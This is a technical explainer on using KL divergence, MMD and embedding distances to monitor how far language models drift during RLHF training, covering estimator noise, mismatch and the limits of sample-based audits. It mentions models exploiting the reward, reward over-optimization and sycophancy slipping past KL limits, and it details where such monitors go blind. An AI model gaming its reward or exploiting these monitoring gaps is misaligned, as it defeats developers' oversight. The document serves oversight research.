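# How reliable divergence estimates are as drift monitors in high dimensions

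## What does a divergence monitor measure?

A divergence monitor is a number that summarizes how far a generative model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same system. Developers compute it repeatedly during training and compare it with a threshold. Auditors use similar numbers to compare two finished models. For language models, the monitor is usually an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The main alternatives are the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and distances between embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network produces from each text.

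In an early example from OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-2 by reinforcement learning. The model continued an excerpt from a book for 24 tokens, and a second network scored the text for positive sentiment. The training algorithm made high-scoring continuations more probable. In one set of runs, the researchers steered the KL between the current model and the starting model towards 8 nats (the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms).

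Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that researchers follow KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. Some teams also set a cutoff. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that finished with a KL above 20, because higher values had tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

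The base distribution, π₀, gives the probability of each output the reference model can produce before optimization. The optimized distribution, π, gives the probabilities after training or selection for a reward. Drift is any difference between the two. Some drift is intended, so "harmful drift" means only changes that lower true quality or safety. Optimization can cause such harm because it uses a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, runs that moved further from the starting model earned more reward but produced less natural text.

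### How optimization moves the outputs

Most reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a KL penalty. In place of the bare reward r(y) for an output y, Ziegler and colleagues maximized

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from π₀. They wanted the penalty to keep the model within the range where the learned reward was still valid. It also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style. In the usual implementation, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward arrives once, at the end of the text, while the penalty falls on every token.

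In the ideal solution to this problem, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If one output scores one unit higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is exp(1/β) times what it was under π₀. That factor is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they set a KL target instead. A controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. In such a run, a flat KL curve reflects the controller, so β is more informative. If β keeps rising, holding the KL at its target requires an increasingly large penalty.

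Drift does not require training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The parameters do not change, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution π, whose reverse KL from π₀ has a simple upper bound in terms of n. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning typically moves the model much further in KL than best-of-n does.

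The KL penalty has recently become less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the systems whose training recipes omit it. The same lecture shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, where KL does not constrain training and is only a monitor. In that run, the reward climbs while the logged KL rises and then wanders.

### Reverse and forward KL

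KL compares two distributions through the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it comes in two directions:

Reverse KL = KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Forward KL = KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over outputs of the optimized model, while forward KL averages over outputs of the base model. Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

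Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a plain one and a flattering one. The base model gives the flattering answer 1 percent of the time and the optimized model gives it 50 percent of the time. Then

reverse KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats,

forward KL = 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The two readings of the same change differ by a factor of two and a half. If training instead removes the flattering answer, reverse KL is only 0.01 nats, while forward KL is infinite, because the base model still produces an answer that the optimized model gives zero probability. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a mathematical distance, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". Language models rarely assign a token a probability of exactly zero, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole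 sequence can be extremely small. Log-ratios then become very large but stay finite.

Training dashboards normally show reverse KL because the training algorithm can estimate it from texts it already samples from the current model. It only has to compute each text's probability under both models. Forward KL needs a separate set of texts from the base model, though a developer can generate that set once and reuse it, since the base model does not change.

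### From tokens to whole texts

A language model builds the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over texts from π gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π₀) = E Σₜ KL( π(· | y₍<t₎) ‖ π₀(· | y₍<t₎) ).

Here y₍<t₎ denotes the tokens before position t, and E denotes an average over texts sampled from the optimized model. The formula compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adds up the results. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this decomposition to build a less noisy estimator, because the comparison at a single position involves only the vocabulary and can be computed exactly.

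The chain rule also shows how much a reading depends on the length of the text. Eight nats over 24 tokens is a third of a nat per token. The optimized model then gives each token it writes 1.4 times the probability the base model gives it, in the geometric mean, and the factor over the whole text is about 3,000. At the same rate per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a KL of 333 nats. A threshold of 20 nats therefore allows 0.83 nats per token in a 24-token continuation but 0.02 in a 1,000-token answer, so a threshold chosen for one task can't be reused for the other. A plot of the mean per token can also stay level while the total rises because the answers are getting longer.

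For models that respond to prompts, researchers usually compute the KL divergence separately for each prompt and report the mean over a collection of prompts. A change that appears only on prompts outside the collection does not affect this mean.

### MMD and embedding distances

MMD does without probabilities. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two outputs are. Every kernel corresponds to a way of describing each output by a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) defines MMD as the distance between the average feature vectors of the two distributions. Its square needs only similarity scores:

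MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b),

where a and a′ are independent outputs from π, and b and b′ independent outputs from π₀. In words, MMD is large when outputs resemble others from their own model more than they resemble outputs from the other model.

In the two-answer example, a kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones gives average feature vectors of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01). The MMD is the distance between them, 0.69. It is not in the same units as the 1.61 nats of reverse KL, and a different kernel would give a different value. If the kernel scored only how close two answers are in length, MMD would be zero when the plain and flattering answers were equally long. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that the kernel must be "characteristic" for MMD to be zero only when the distributions are identical.

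Embedding distances apply a similar idea to the output of a neural network, which turns each text or image into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. The analyst can compare two sets of vectors using the distance between their centres, MMD, or the Fréchet distance, which also accounts for their spread. The choice of network determines which texts or images count as close, much as the choice of kernel does in MMD.

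### What a summary of the outputs can lose

Lengths, classifier verdicts and embeddings are all functions of the output. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on what such functions can show. For any function f,

KL( f(π) ‖ f(π₀) ) ≤ KL(π‖π₀),

where f(π) is the distribution of f(y) when y comes from π. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts it in terms of discrimination: transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart.

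The proof applies the chain rule, which holds for any pair of quantities and not just for successive tokens, to a text y and its summary f(y). Because the text determines the summary, the KL of the pair equals the KL of the text alone. The chain rule splits this KL into the KL of the summary and the average KL that remains among texts with the same summary. The second term is what the summary loses, and it cannot be negative, so the KL of the summary is at most the KL of the text. For example, answer length captures all of the KL if training changes how often the model writes long answers but not the distribution of answers at each length, and none of it if training changes the answers but not their lengths.

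The inequality also gives a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions. If a reliable classifier finds that flattery has risen from 1 to 50 percent of answers, the reverse KL between them must be at least 1.61 nats, whatever else has changed. These bounds apply to true divergences, but an estimate of KL on embeddings can exceed the true KL on texts through sampling error alone.

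### Why dimension matters

These quantities are easy to measure when there are only two possible answers, as in the example. One counts how often each answer appears and puts the frequencies into the formula. This is impractical for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², possible 24-token continuations. Most of these are gibberish, but restricting the count to plausible text helps little. Even a model with only ten equally likely choices at each position can write 10²⁴ different continuations, and each additional token multiplies that number by ten. If one drew a million texts from this model and another million from an identical copy, the expected number of matches between the two samples would be one trillionth.

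Counting therefore fails, and so does the exact-match kernel. The standard unbiased estimate of MMD², which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, replaces each average in the formula with an average over pairs of distinct samples. When no text occurs twice, every pair scores zero, so the estimate is zero however different the two models are. A usable kernel has to give a partial score to texts that are similar but not identical, so someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

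A developer with both models can use their probabilities to compute the log-ratio exactly for any single text, even if nobody ever generates that text again. But the developer can't compute the exact average over all texts. Amini and colleagues note that there are infinitely many possible strings and that no efficient exact method should be expected for neural language models, so practitioners average over a sample.

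### Two kinds of access

KL monitoring takes little compute when a developer has both models, because the developer can run any text through each of them and read off its probability. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe KL as the default metric during training and class it as a "grey-box" method, one that needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal workings.

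An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a service and collect the answers cannot compute the log-ratio. The auditor can try to estimate KL from these samples, which is far harder when texts almost never repeat, or use MMD or an embedding distance, which need only the outputs. The choice of monitor therefore depends largely on the kind of access, even before considering which monitor is best at finding harm.

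### Three gaps between the reading and the harm

A number on a dashboard can mislead in three separate ways, and a remedy for one need not help with the others.

The estimate differs from the true divergence. The average of sampled log-ratios is correct in expectation, but a particular sample can give a negative value, even though the true KL is never negative. Sample-based distances also fluctuate, and the measured distance between two sets of outputs from the same model will seldom be exactly zero. Using more samples or a better estimator reduces the difference between the estimate and the true value.

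Collecting more samples does not reduce the gap between a divergence and a proxy for it. An analyst may report an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling instead of estimating the divergence itself, and the bound may be loose. Or the analyst may compare embeddings, which misses any change that the embedding leaves out, even with unlimited data.

Finally, even an exact KL value doesn't measure how much a change in behavior matters. KL adds up log-ratios without regard to what the tokens mean. Wang and colleagues argue on these grounds that a model can take up a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL, and that over-optimization of the reward often occurs even under strict KL limits. The 8 nats in the GPT-2 runs are enough to make a model always do something that the base model did once in about 3,000 attempts. The KL is the same whether the new habit is a cheerful opening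 phrase or a false medical claim.

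## How accurate is a KL estimate when both models' probabilities are known?

When a developer averages exact log-ratios over a sample of texts, the error depends on how much the log-ratio varies across texts, not on the number of possible texts. A few hundred samples can therefore give a usable estimate of reverse KL for a language model, even when no text occurs twice. An auditor who has only samples, without the models' probabilities, cannot use this method.

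The number of samples the developer needs depends on the size of the drift and the formula used to estimate KL. The formula that works best for small drift can fail badly for large drift.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training libraries follow, compared three estimators. Each takes a text y sampled from the optimized model and the ratio r = π₀(y) / π(y):

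k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The developer computes one of these for every sampled text and averages the results.

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so it is unbiased: its expected value is exactly the reverse KL. A single value is negative whenever the base model gives the sampled text a higher probability than the optimized model does. Such texts exist whenever the models differ, because probabilities add up to 1 and a model can make some texts more likely only by making others less likely. It usually still writes some of the texts that have become less likely. In the two-answer example, where training raises the flattering answer from 1 to 50 percent, k1 is 3.91 for a flattering answer and −0.68 for a plain one. The average is the correct 1.61 nats, but no single draw comes close to it.

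k2 is never negative, but it is biased. To see why it approximates KL at all, note that r has an average of 1 over samples from π:

E r = Σ π(y) · π₀(y)/π(y) = Σ π₀(y) = 1.

If u = log r, then r = eᵘ, which is about 1 + u + u²/2 when u is small. Because r averages 1, the average of u + u²/2 must be close to zero. The KL is the average of −u, so it is close to the average of k2, which is u²/2. The approximation is poor when the log-ratios are large. In the two-answer example, k2 averages 3.94, more than twice the true value.

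k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Since r − 1 averages zero, the sum is still unbiased. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate, and it helps if it tends to be high when the original quantity is low. Here it does, because a large r means a low k1. Any multiple of r − 1 would keep the estimator unbiased. Schulman chose a multiple of exactly 1 because log r never exceeds r − 1, which makes every value of k3 zero or positive. In the two-answer example k3 is 2.93 for a flattering answer and 0.30 for a plain one. The average is again 1.61, and the standard deviation falls from 2.3 to 1.3.

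The average of r is 1 only if the optimized model can still produce everything the base model can. Suppose training removes the plain answer. Every sample is then the flattering answer, and the reverse KL is log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, but k3 gives 0.01 − 1 + 4.61 = 3.62. The estimate is too low by 0.99, the probability the base model gave the plain answer.

### How the noise grows with the drift

A Gaussian example shows how the estimators behave as the drift grows. Let π be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let π₀ have the same shape with its mean shifted to m. For a draw x from π,

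k1 = m²/2 − m·x.

This is itself normally distributed. Its mean is m²/2, the true KL, and its standard deviation is m, which equals √(2·KL).

The relation is not special to bell curves on a line. It holds whenever the log-ratio is roughly normal, as a sum of many token terms may be, because the requirement that r average 1 forces the variance of a normal log-ratio to be twice its mean. The same assumption gives the mean and spread of all three estimators for a single draw:

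| True KL (nats) | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.10 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 0.005 ± 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 1.0 | 0.63 ± 0.87 | 0.50 ± 0.85 |
| 6.76 | 6.76 ± 3.7 | 29.6 ± 27 | 6.76 ± 860 |

The first two rows agree with Schulman's simulations, which used ten million draws. From these he judged k3 to be "a strictly better estimator" than k2. But his largest test had a KL of 0.5 nats, and the KL between a fine-tuned language model and its base model is often much larger over whole texts.

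For k1, noise is the main problem when the drift is small. A standard error of 10 percent of the KL takes about 200/KL samples, which is 40,000 at 0.005 nats, 400 at 0.5 nats and 30 at 6.76 nats. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, about a third of batches of 64 samples would average below zero, so a slightly negative reading early in training doesn't indicate a bug.

k3 removes most of this noise when the models are close. Its variance in the Gaussian example is exp(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL, against 2·KL for k1. The two are equal at about 0.63 nats. Below that k3 is less noisy, and above it k3 quickly becomes useless.

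### Why k3 tends to read low after a large change

The trouble comes from r, whose variance is exp(2·KL) − 1. At 6.76 nats, r has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of about 860. Half of all draws have an r below about 0.001, and a few very large values bring the mean up to 1. The largest 1 percent of draws account for 91 percent of the mean, and the largest 1 in 4,000 account for 58 percent.

A small sample will usually contain none of these draws. The average of r is then close to 0 instead of 1, and since k3 equals k1 plus r − 1, the k3 average is almost one nat lower than the k1 average from the same texts. It cannot be more than one nat lower, because r is never negative. Very rarely, a text with an enormous r pushes the k3 average far too high. These overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, so k3 is still unbiased, but a developer who looks at one dashboard will nearly always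 see an underestimate.

The base model readily writes such texts, but the optimized model has almost stopped writing them. The noise in k3 therefore comes mainly from behavior that training has suppressed, even though reverse KL gives that behavior little weight.

Using a smaller multiple of r − 1 would avoid the problem, but it would barely reduce the variance when drift is large. In the Gaussian example, the best multiple is 2·KL / (exp(2·KL) − 1), which is also the share of k1's variance that the correction removes. It is about 0.58 at 0.5 nats and 0.00002 at 6.76 nats. For large drift over whole texts, the best choice is practically k1 itself.

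### Exact KL at each token

The estimator that Amini and colleagues built on the chain rule also uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not pick, which k1 ignores:

1. Sample a text from the optimized model.
2. At each position, run both models on the tokens so far and take their full next-token distributions.
3. Compute the exact KL between these two distributions by summing over the vocabulary.
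4. Add up the results over all positions, then average over the sampled texts.

The general technique, Rao–Blackwellization, replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the information, which here is the prefix (the tokens before the current position). The log-ratio of the next token depends on which token the model samples, and the exact KL at that position is the average of the log-ratio over all possible tokens. By the chain rule, the sum over positions is still unbiased, and it is never negative because each term is a KL.

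Summing over the vocabulary adds a modest amount of computation. Sampling already requires a score for every vocabulary item at every position, so the sum does not change how the total computation grows. However, the sum requires both models' full distributions, and the software that generates the text may return only the probabilities of the top few tokens.

Some noise remains because the prefixes are still random. If the two models differ by the same amount after every prefix, one sampled text of a given length gives the exact KL for that length. In the two-answer example, if each answer is a single token, the estimator returns 1.61 on every draw. But if the models differ only after an opening that the optimized model rarely writes, most samples miss the difference and a few contain a lot of it, and exact sums over the vocabulary don't reduce that variation.

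The paper also states a theorem that the estimator's variance never exceeds that of k1. This holds for each position taken alone, but not always for the total. Suppose the base model opens with A 20 percent of the time and with B otherwise, and after B it writes C as the second token a quarter of the time. A filter keeps every text that opens with A, but keeps those that open with B only if C comes next. The filter keeps 40 percent of all texts, so each surviving text becomes 2.5 times as likely, and k1 is log 2.5 = 0.92 nats on every draw. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator has the same average, but it gives 0.22 for texts that open with A and 1.61 for those that open with B. With k1, a low log-ratio on the first token is offset exactly by a high one on the second, and averaging over the vocabulary removes this offset. Trained models are unlikely to show such exact cancellation, but the reduction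 in variance still has to be measured rather than assumed.

### The estimators on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues did measure it, with a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews as the base model. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to fine-tune that model to write positive reviews. They took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations for each prompt.

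With one sample per estimate, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator gave 6.76 ± 0.11, and k3, computed on whole texts, gave 6.28 ± 2.54. With ten samples, the spreads fell to 0.05 for k1, 0.03 for the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and 0.79 for k3, but k3 still averaged 6.28.

The spreads are probably for an average over all 512 prompts, since the Gaussian formula predicts 3.7/√512 = 0.16 for k1, which matches the observed value. If so, the estimate from a single text would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 nats. Reducing the spread from 0.16 to 0.11 is about as useful as doubling the number of samples, but k1 was already accurate to within a few percent.

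The other two estimators in the comparison brought no visible gain. The first adds to k1 the best multiple of r − 1, estimated from 1,000 samples. Its spread was the same as plain k1's, as the Gaussian calculation would predict. The second, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each distinct text according to its chance of appearing in the sample, which is nearly the same as taking a plain average when texts almost never repeat.

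The paper attributes the low k3 value to numerical instability in computing r, but rare draws could also explain it. On the same samples, the k3 average differs from the k1 average by the average of r minus 1, so a gap of 0.48 nats means that r averaged 0.52 instead of its expected value of 1. Missing a few texts with very high r would lower the average this way even if r were computed exactly, and the published figures are consistent with either cause. The paper's explanation of the high variance suggests rare draws, because the fine-tuned model occasionally responded to neutral and negative prompts with a negative review that had a much higher probability under the base model.

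Even the error bar of ±2.54 is probably too small. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 57 for a single text, but the Gaussian formula gives 860. The measured spread of r depends on texts even rarer than those that determine its mean, so a developer cannot rely on the error bar to reveal the problem.

### Long texts and the unit of reporting

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) point out in *To Reason or to Fabricate* that the variance of a text's summed log-ratio grows with the text's length. The relative error of k1 still shrinks with length if every token contributes about equally and independently, because KL and variance then both grow in proportion to length. A text four times as long has four times the KL but only twice the standard deviation, so the relative error is half as large. When k3 is computed on whole texts, it depends on r, a product over tokens whose variance grows exponentially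 with length.

Training software avoids this by computing k3 for each token and adding up the results, which is still unbiased for the whole text. Suppose that 6.76 nats are spread evenly and independently over 200 tokens. Each token then has a KL of 0.034 nats, where k3 works well, and the Gaussian formulas give the total a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 3.7 for k1 and 860 for k3 computed on the whole text. Readers of a paper or dashboard that reports "k3" need to know which version was used, because the two versions' standard deviations differ by a factor of more than a thousand in this example.

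The advantage disappears if the drift is concentrated on a few tokens. If the same 6.76 nats are spread over only ten tokens, each has 0.68 nats, and k3 per token is slightly noisier than k1. Li, Zhou and Lan found such concentration in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared a model in training with the older copy that was generating its texts. In one set of runs, 1 percent of the tokens accounted for 78 percent of the summed log-ratio at step 5, but only 11 percent by step 40.

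Per-token figures are also ambiguous, because there are two ways to average. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, and each has a summed log-ratio of 10 nats. Dividing the combined log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 20/1,100 = 0.018 nats per token. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives (0.1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055, about three times as much. Multiplying the first figure by the mean response length recovers the KL per response, but this doesn't work for the second, which gives more weight to tokens in short responses. A developer who logs each response's total and length can compute either figure later.

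### From the estimate to the training loss

Noise in the KL term also affects training. Amini and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the film-review task five times with a gradient based on k1 and five times with a Rao–Blackwellized one. The k1 runs ended at widely varying rewards and KL values, while the Rao–Blackwellized runs consistently combined high reward with moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each method at various penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, the Rao–Blackwellized method produced 76 percent overall and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5 nats. These results come from one small model and one task.

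An accurate KL estimate can still give the wrong gradient, so a dashboard can show the correct KL while the penalty meant to limit it does not work as intended. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why. The model's parameters affect KL by determining both the log-ratio of each text and which texts the model writes. When a programmer puts an estimate into the loss function, automatic differentiation follows only the log-ratio and treats the sampled texts as fixed. For k1, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without limiting drift. For k3, it is the gradient of forward KL instead of reverse KL. k2 gives the right gradient, although it is a biased estimator of KL. When the software applies any of these token by token, the gradient also omits each token's effect on later ones. The choice of estimator made little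 difference in Tang and Munos's runs with small drift, but with large drift the k3 loss barely reduced reverse KL. A programmer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares these options on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, trained stably and scored best. k3 in the loss was also stable but scored lower, k1 in the loss was often unstable, and k3 in the reward led to collapse.

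### When the samples come from another distribution

All of these estimators assume that the texts come from π, the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. Large training systems often violate this assumption. One program generates the texts, another computes the probabilities and updates the model, and the generating program may run on older parameters. If the texts really come from a distribution q, the average of k1 is

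KL(q‖π₀) − KL(q‖π).

The second term does not shrink with more samples, and it can make the reading negative. As an extreme case, suppose the generating program in the two-answer example still runs the base model. The average of k1 is then −0.64 nats, the negative of the forward KL, and further drift lowers it. A k1 average that stays negative over many samples is therefore a sign of mismatch. The k3 average does not reveal the mismatch, because on the same samples it is 0.32 nats, which is plausible but only a fifth of the true value.

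When an older model, π_old, wrote the texts, the standard correction multiplies each text's contribution by π(y)/π_old(y). As with r, a few texts can dominate the average. Li and colleagues tracked this problem using the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. In training runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, they computed it from the per-token ratios between the current and older models. It fell below half the batch when the mean log-ratio was 0.15 nats per token in magnitude. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, it would not have fallen that far until the mean reached 0.35. Real ratios can therefore have heavier tails than the Gaussian example suggests, and the limits derived from that example may be optimistic.

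Amini and colleagues found that common implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, use a shortcut that weights the texts correctly but puts the old model's probabilities inside the logarithm. This makes the estimate too low by KL(π‖π_old). The error is tolerable during training, because PPO separately limits how far the model moves from its older copy, but it makes the estimate wrong as a measurement of drift from the base model. Applying Rao–Blackwellization to the estimate in the obvious way adds further bias.

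Many systems truncate sampling with a top-p rule, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the software reports rescaled probabilities for the sampled model and full ones for the base model, two identical models can appear to differ by up to log(1/0.95) = 0.051 nats per token, or 51 nats over 1,000 tokens. If it reports full probabilities for both, the log-ratios are right, but they are averaged over texts drawn from the truncated distribution instead of the full one. Li and colleagues recommend that the sampler report the distribution it drew from. The developer still has to decide whether to treat the truncated or the full distribution as the optimized model. Users see the truncated outputs, but if the base model is truncated too, reverse KL is infinite whenever the optimized model can pick a token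 that the base model's truncation removes.

Even with identical parameters, the generating and training programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability is small, but that for extreme tokens it can reach 1.0, the largest possible. Li and colleagues found a discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token when the generating program stored the model in a compressed 8-bit format, and less than 0.001 in the usual 16-bit format. On long responses the 8-bit discrepancy added up to 8.9 nats, more than the entire drift of the fine-tuned GPT-2. It stayed nearly constant during training and did little harm to the updates after a suitable correction, but a monitor that takes π from one program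 and π₀ from the other would count it as drift. Computing both probabilities in the same program removes this offset, though the texts still come from a slightly different distribution.

Other steps in the pipeline can have similar effects. If the software converts text from tokens to characters and back, the tokens may change, and the probabilities belong to a different sequence. If it discards texts with low reward or postpones long ones, the remaining batch is no longer a fair sample of the model's outputs.

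Computing next-token KLs exactly does not correct for prefixes sampled from the wrong model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correction at a single token repairs the distribution of that token given the prefix, but not the distribution of the prefixes themselves. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator has the same limitation. On texts from an older model, it measures exactly how the current model would continue passages that it might no longer write.

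Li and colleagues observed this consequence when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps while the program that generated text kept the initial parameters. In two of three runs with one of the correction methods, accuracy fell below that of the initial model and the answers shrank to about 26 tokens. Yet on prefixes from the initial model, the exact next-token KL between the collapsed models and normally trained ones was no larger than the KL between two normal runs. The collapse showed in the KL only when the researchers sampled texts from the trained models and computed those models' KL from the initial model. About 90 percent of that KL came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14 percent before the collapse.

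## How tight are the bounds that stand in for an estimate?

A developer who can compute the probabilities of sampled texts under both models does not need a bound, because the average log-ratio (k1) estimates reverse KL directly. In other settings, some of these probabilities are unavailable. An outside auditor sees only the outputs. A developer who uses best-of-n sampling can compute the base model's probability for the winning output, but cannot easily compute the probability that best-of-n returns it. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and the probability of the finished image is hard to compute.

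Analysts in these settings often report a lower or upper bound on KL. A lower bound can stay small despite large drift, and an upper bound can be large when nothing has changed. In some common cases the bound's error is larger than the KL.

### Lower bounds from samples

Many sample-based methods rely on an inequality due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. For any bounded function f that assigns a score to each output,

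KL(π‖π₀) ≥ E f(y) − log E exp(f(y₀)),

where y is an output of the optimized model and y₀ an output of the base model. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof. Let ρ be the distribution that results from multiplying each base probability π₀(y) by exp(f(y)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The right-hand side is then the average of log(ρ/π₀) over outputs of the optimized model. The true KL is larger than this average by KL(π‖ρ), which cannot be negative.

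The bound is exact when ρ equals π, as it does when f is the log-ratio log(π/π₀). In the two-answer example, where training raises the probability of the flattering answer from 1 to 50 percent, a function that scores the flattering answer 2 and the plain one 0 gives a bound of 0.94 nats. Raising the score from 2 to 4.6 gives the full divergence of 1.61 nats.

In practice, analysts train a neural network to find a good f. The best-known version is the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE). Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It is the KL divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the one they would have if independent, so results about estimating it usually apply to drift as well.

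Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. With equal numbers of outputs from each model, an ideal classifier's odds that a text y came from the optimized model equal π(y)/π₀(y). A text with a 90 percent chance of coming from the optimized model therefore has a ratio of 9. The average log-odds over the optimized model's outputs estimates reverse KL, and the log-odds can also serve as f in the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

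The inequality holds for exact averages, but an auditor has only samples. Because long texts almost never repeat, a flexible network can learn to give every sampled optimized output a score of F and every sampled base output a score of 0. The formula then returns F, however large, even if the two models are identical. Testing the network on fresh outputs removes this error, but the second average can still depend on base outputs too rare to appear in the sample. McAllester and Stratos point out that N samples have at least a one-in-four chance of missing a kind of output that has probability 1/N. If such outputs score F, they add exp(F)/N to the average, so a bound that allows for them cannot exceed F − log(exp(F)/N) = log N.

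### Why no method can certify more than log N

McAllester and Stratos prove that the same limit applies to every distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on KL. A bound is distribution-free if it is valid whatever the two distributions are, and high-confidence if it exceeds the true KL with probability at most δ, for example 1 percent. Even if π is known completely, such a bound computed from N samples of π₀ is at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

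The proof imagines a second base model that usually writes like π₀ but takes its output from π once in N times:

π₀′ = (1 − 1/N) π₀ + (1/N) π.

This model, π₀′, gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that π gives it. The log-ratio log(π/π₀′) therefore never exceeds log N, and neither does the KL. On samples from π₀′, a valid method reports more than log N with probability at most δ.

However, with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 1/4 for any N of 2 or more, none of the N samples comes from π. The samples then look exactly like samples from π₀. Even if all the method's errors fell in these cases, its bound would exceed log N in at most a fraction 4δ of them. So the probability that the bound exceeds log N must also be at most 4δ when the samples really come from π₀.

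This means that an auditor with N outputs from the base model cannot rule out that it already shows the new behavior about once in N times. Certifying 20 nats takes at least e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, base outputs. Certifying the 6.76 nats of the fine-tuned GPT-2 takes at least 860, and certifying the 333 nats of a thousand-token answer that drifts by a third of a nat per token would take about 10¹⁴⁵. With a million outputs, an auditor can certify at most 13.8 nats.

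*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem for the more common case, in which the auditor has only samples from both models. For forward KL, the two models swap roles, and N is the number of outputs from the optimized model. A developer who has the base model's probabilities can avoid the limit, because those probabilities show directly how rarely the base model would write a given text.

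### What samples can still establish

The theorem limits how much drift an auditor can certify, but a bound far below log N can still show that drift exists. Suppose an auditor draws 500 answers from each model in the two-answer example, and 250 of the optimized model's answers and 5 of the base model's are flattering. With 95 percent confidence, the optimized rate is at least 45.5 percent and the base rate is at most 2.3 percent. By the data-processing inequality, reverse KL is then at least about 1.0 nat, regardless of how else the model has changed.

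An auditor who knows the form of the models' distributions can also certify more than log N. Suppose both are known to be Gaussian with a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, and their means differ by 6.3, which gives a KL of 20 nats. With a thousand samples from each, the auditor can estimate the difference in means to within about 0.045 and the KL to within about 0.3 nats, even though log 1,000 is only 6.9. This works because the Gaussian assumption rules out the mixture used in the proof. No comparable assumption is available for the outputs of a language model.

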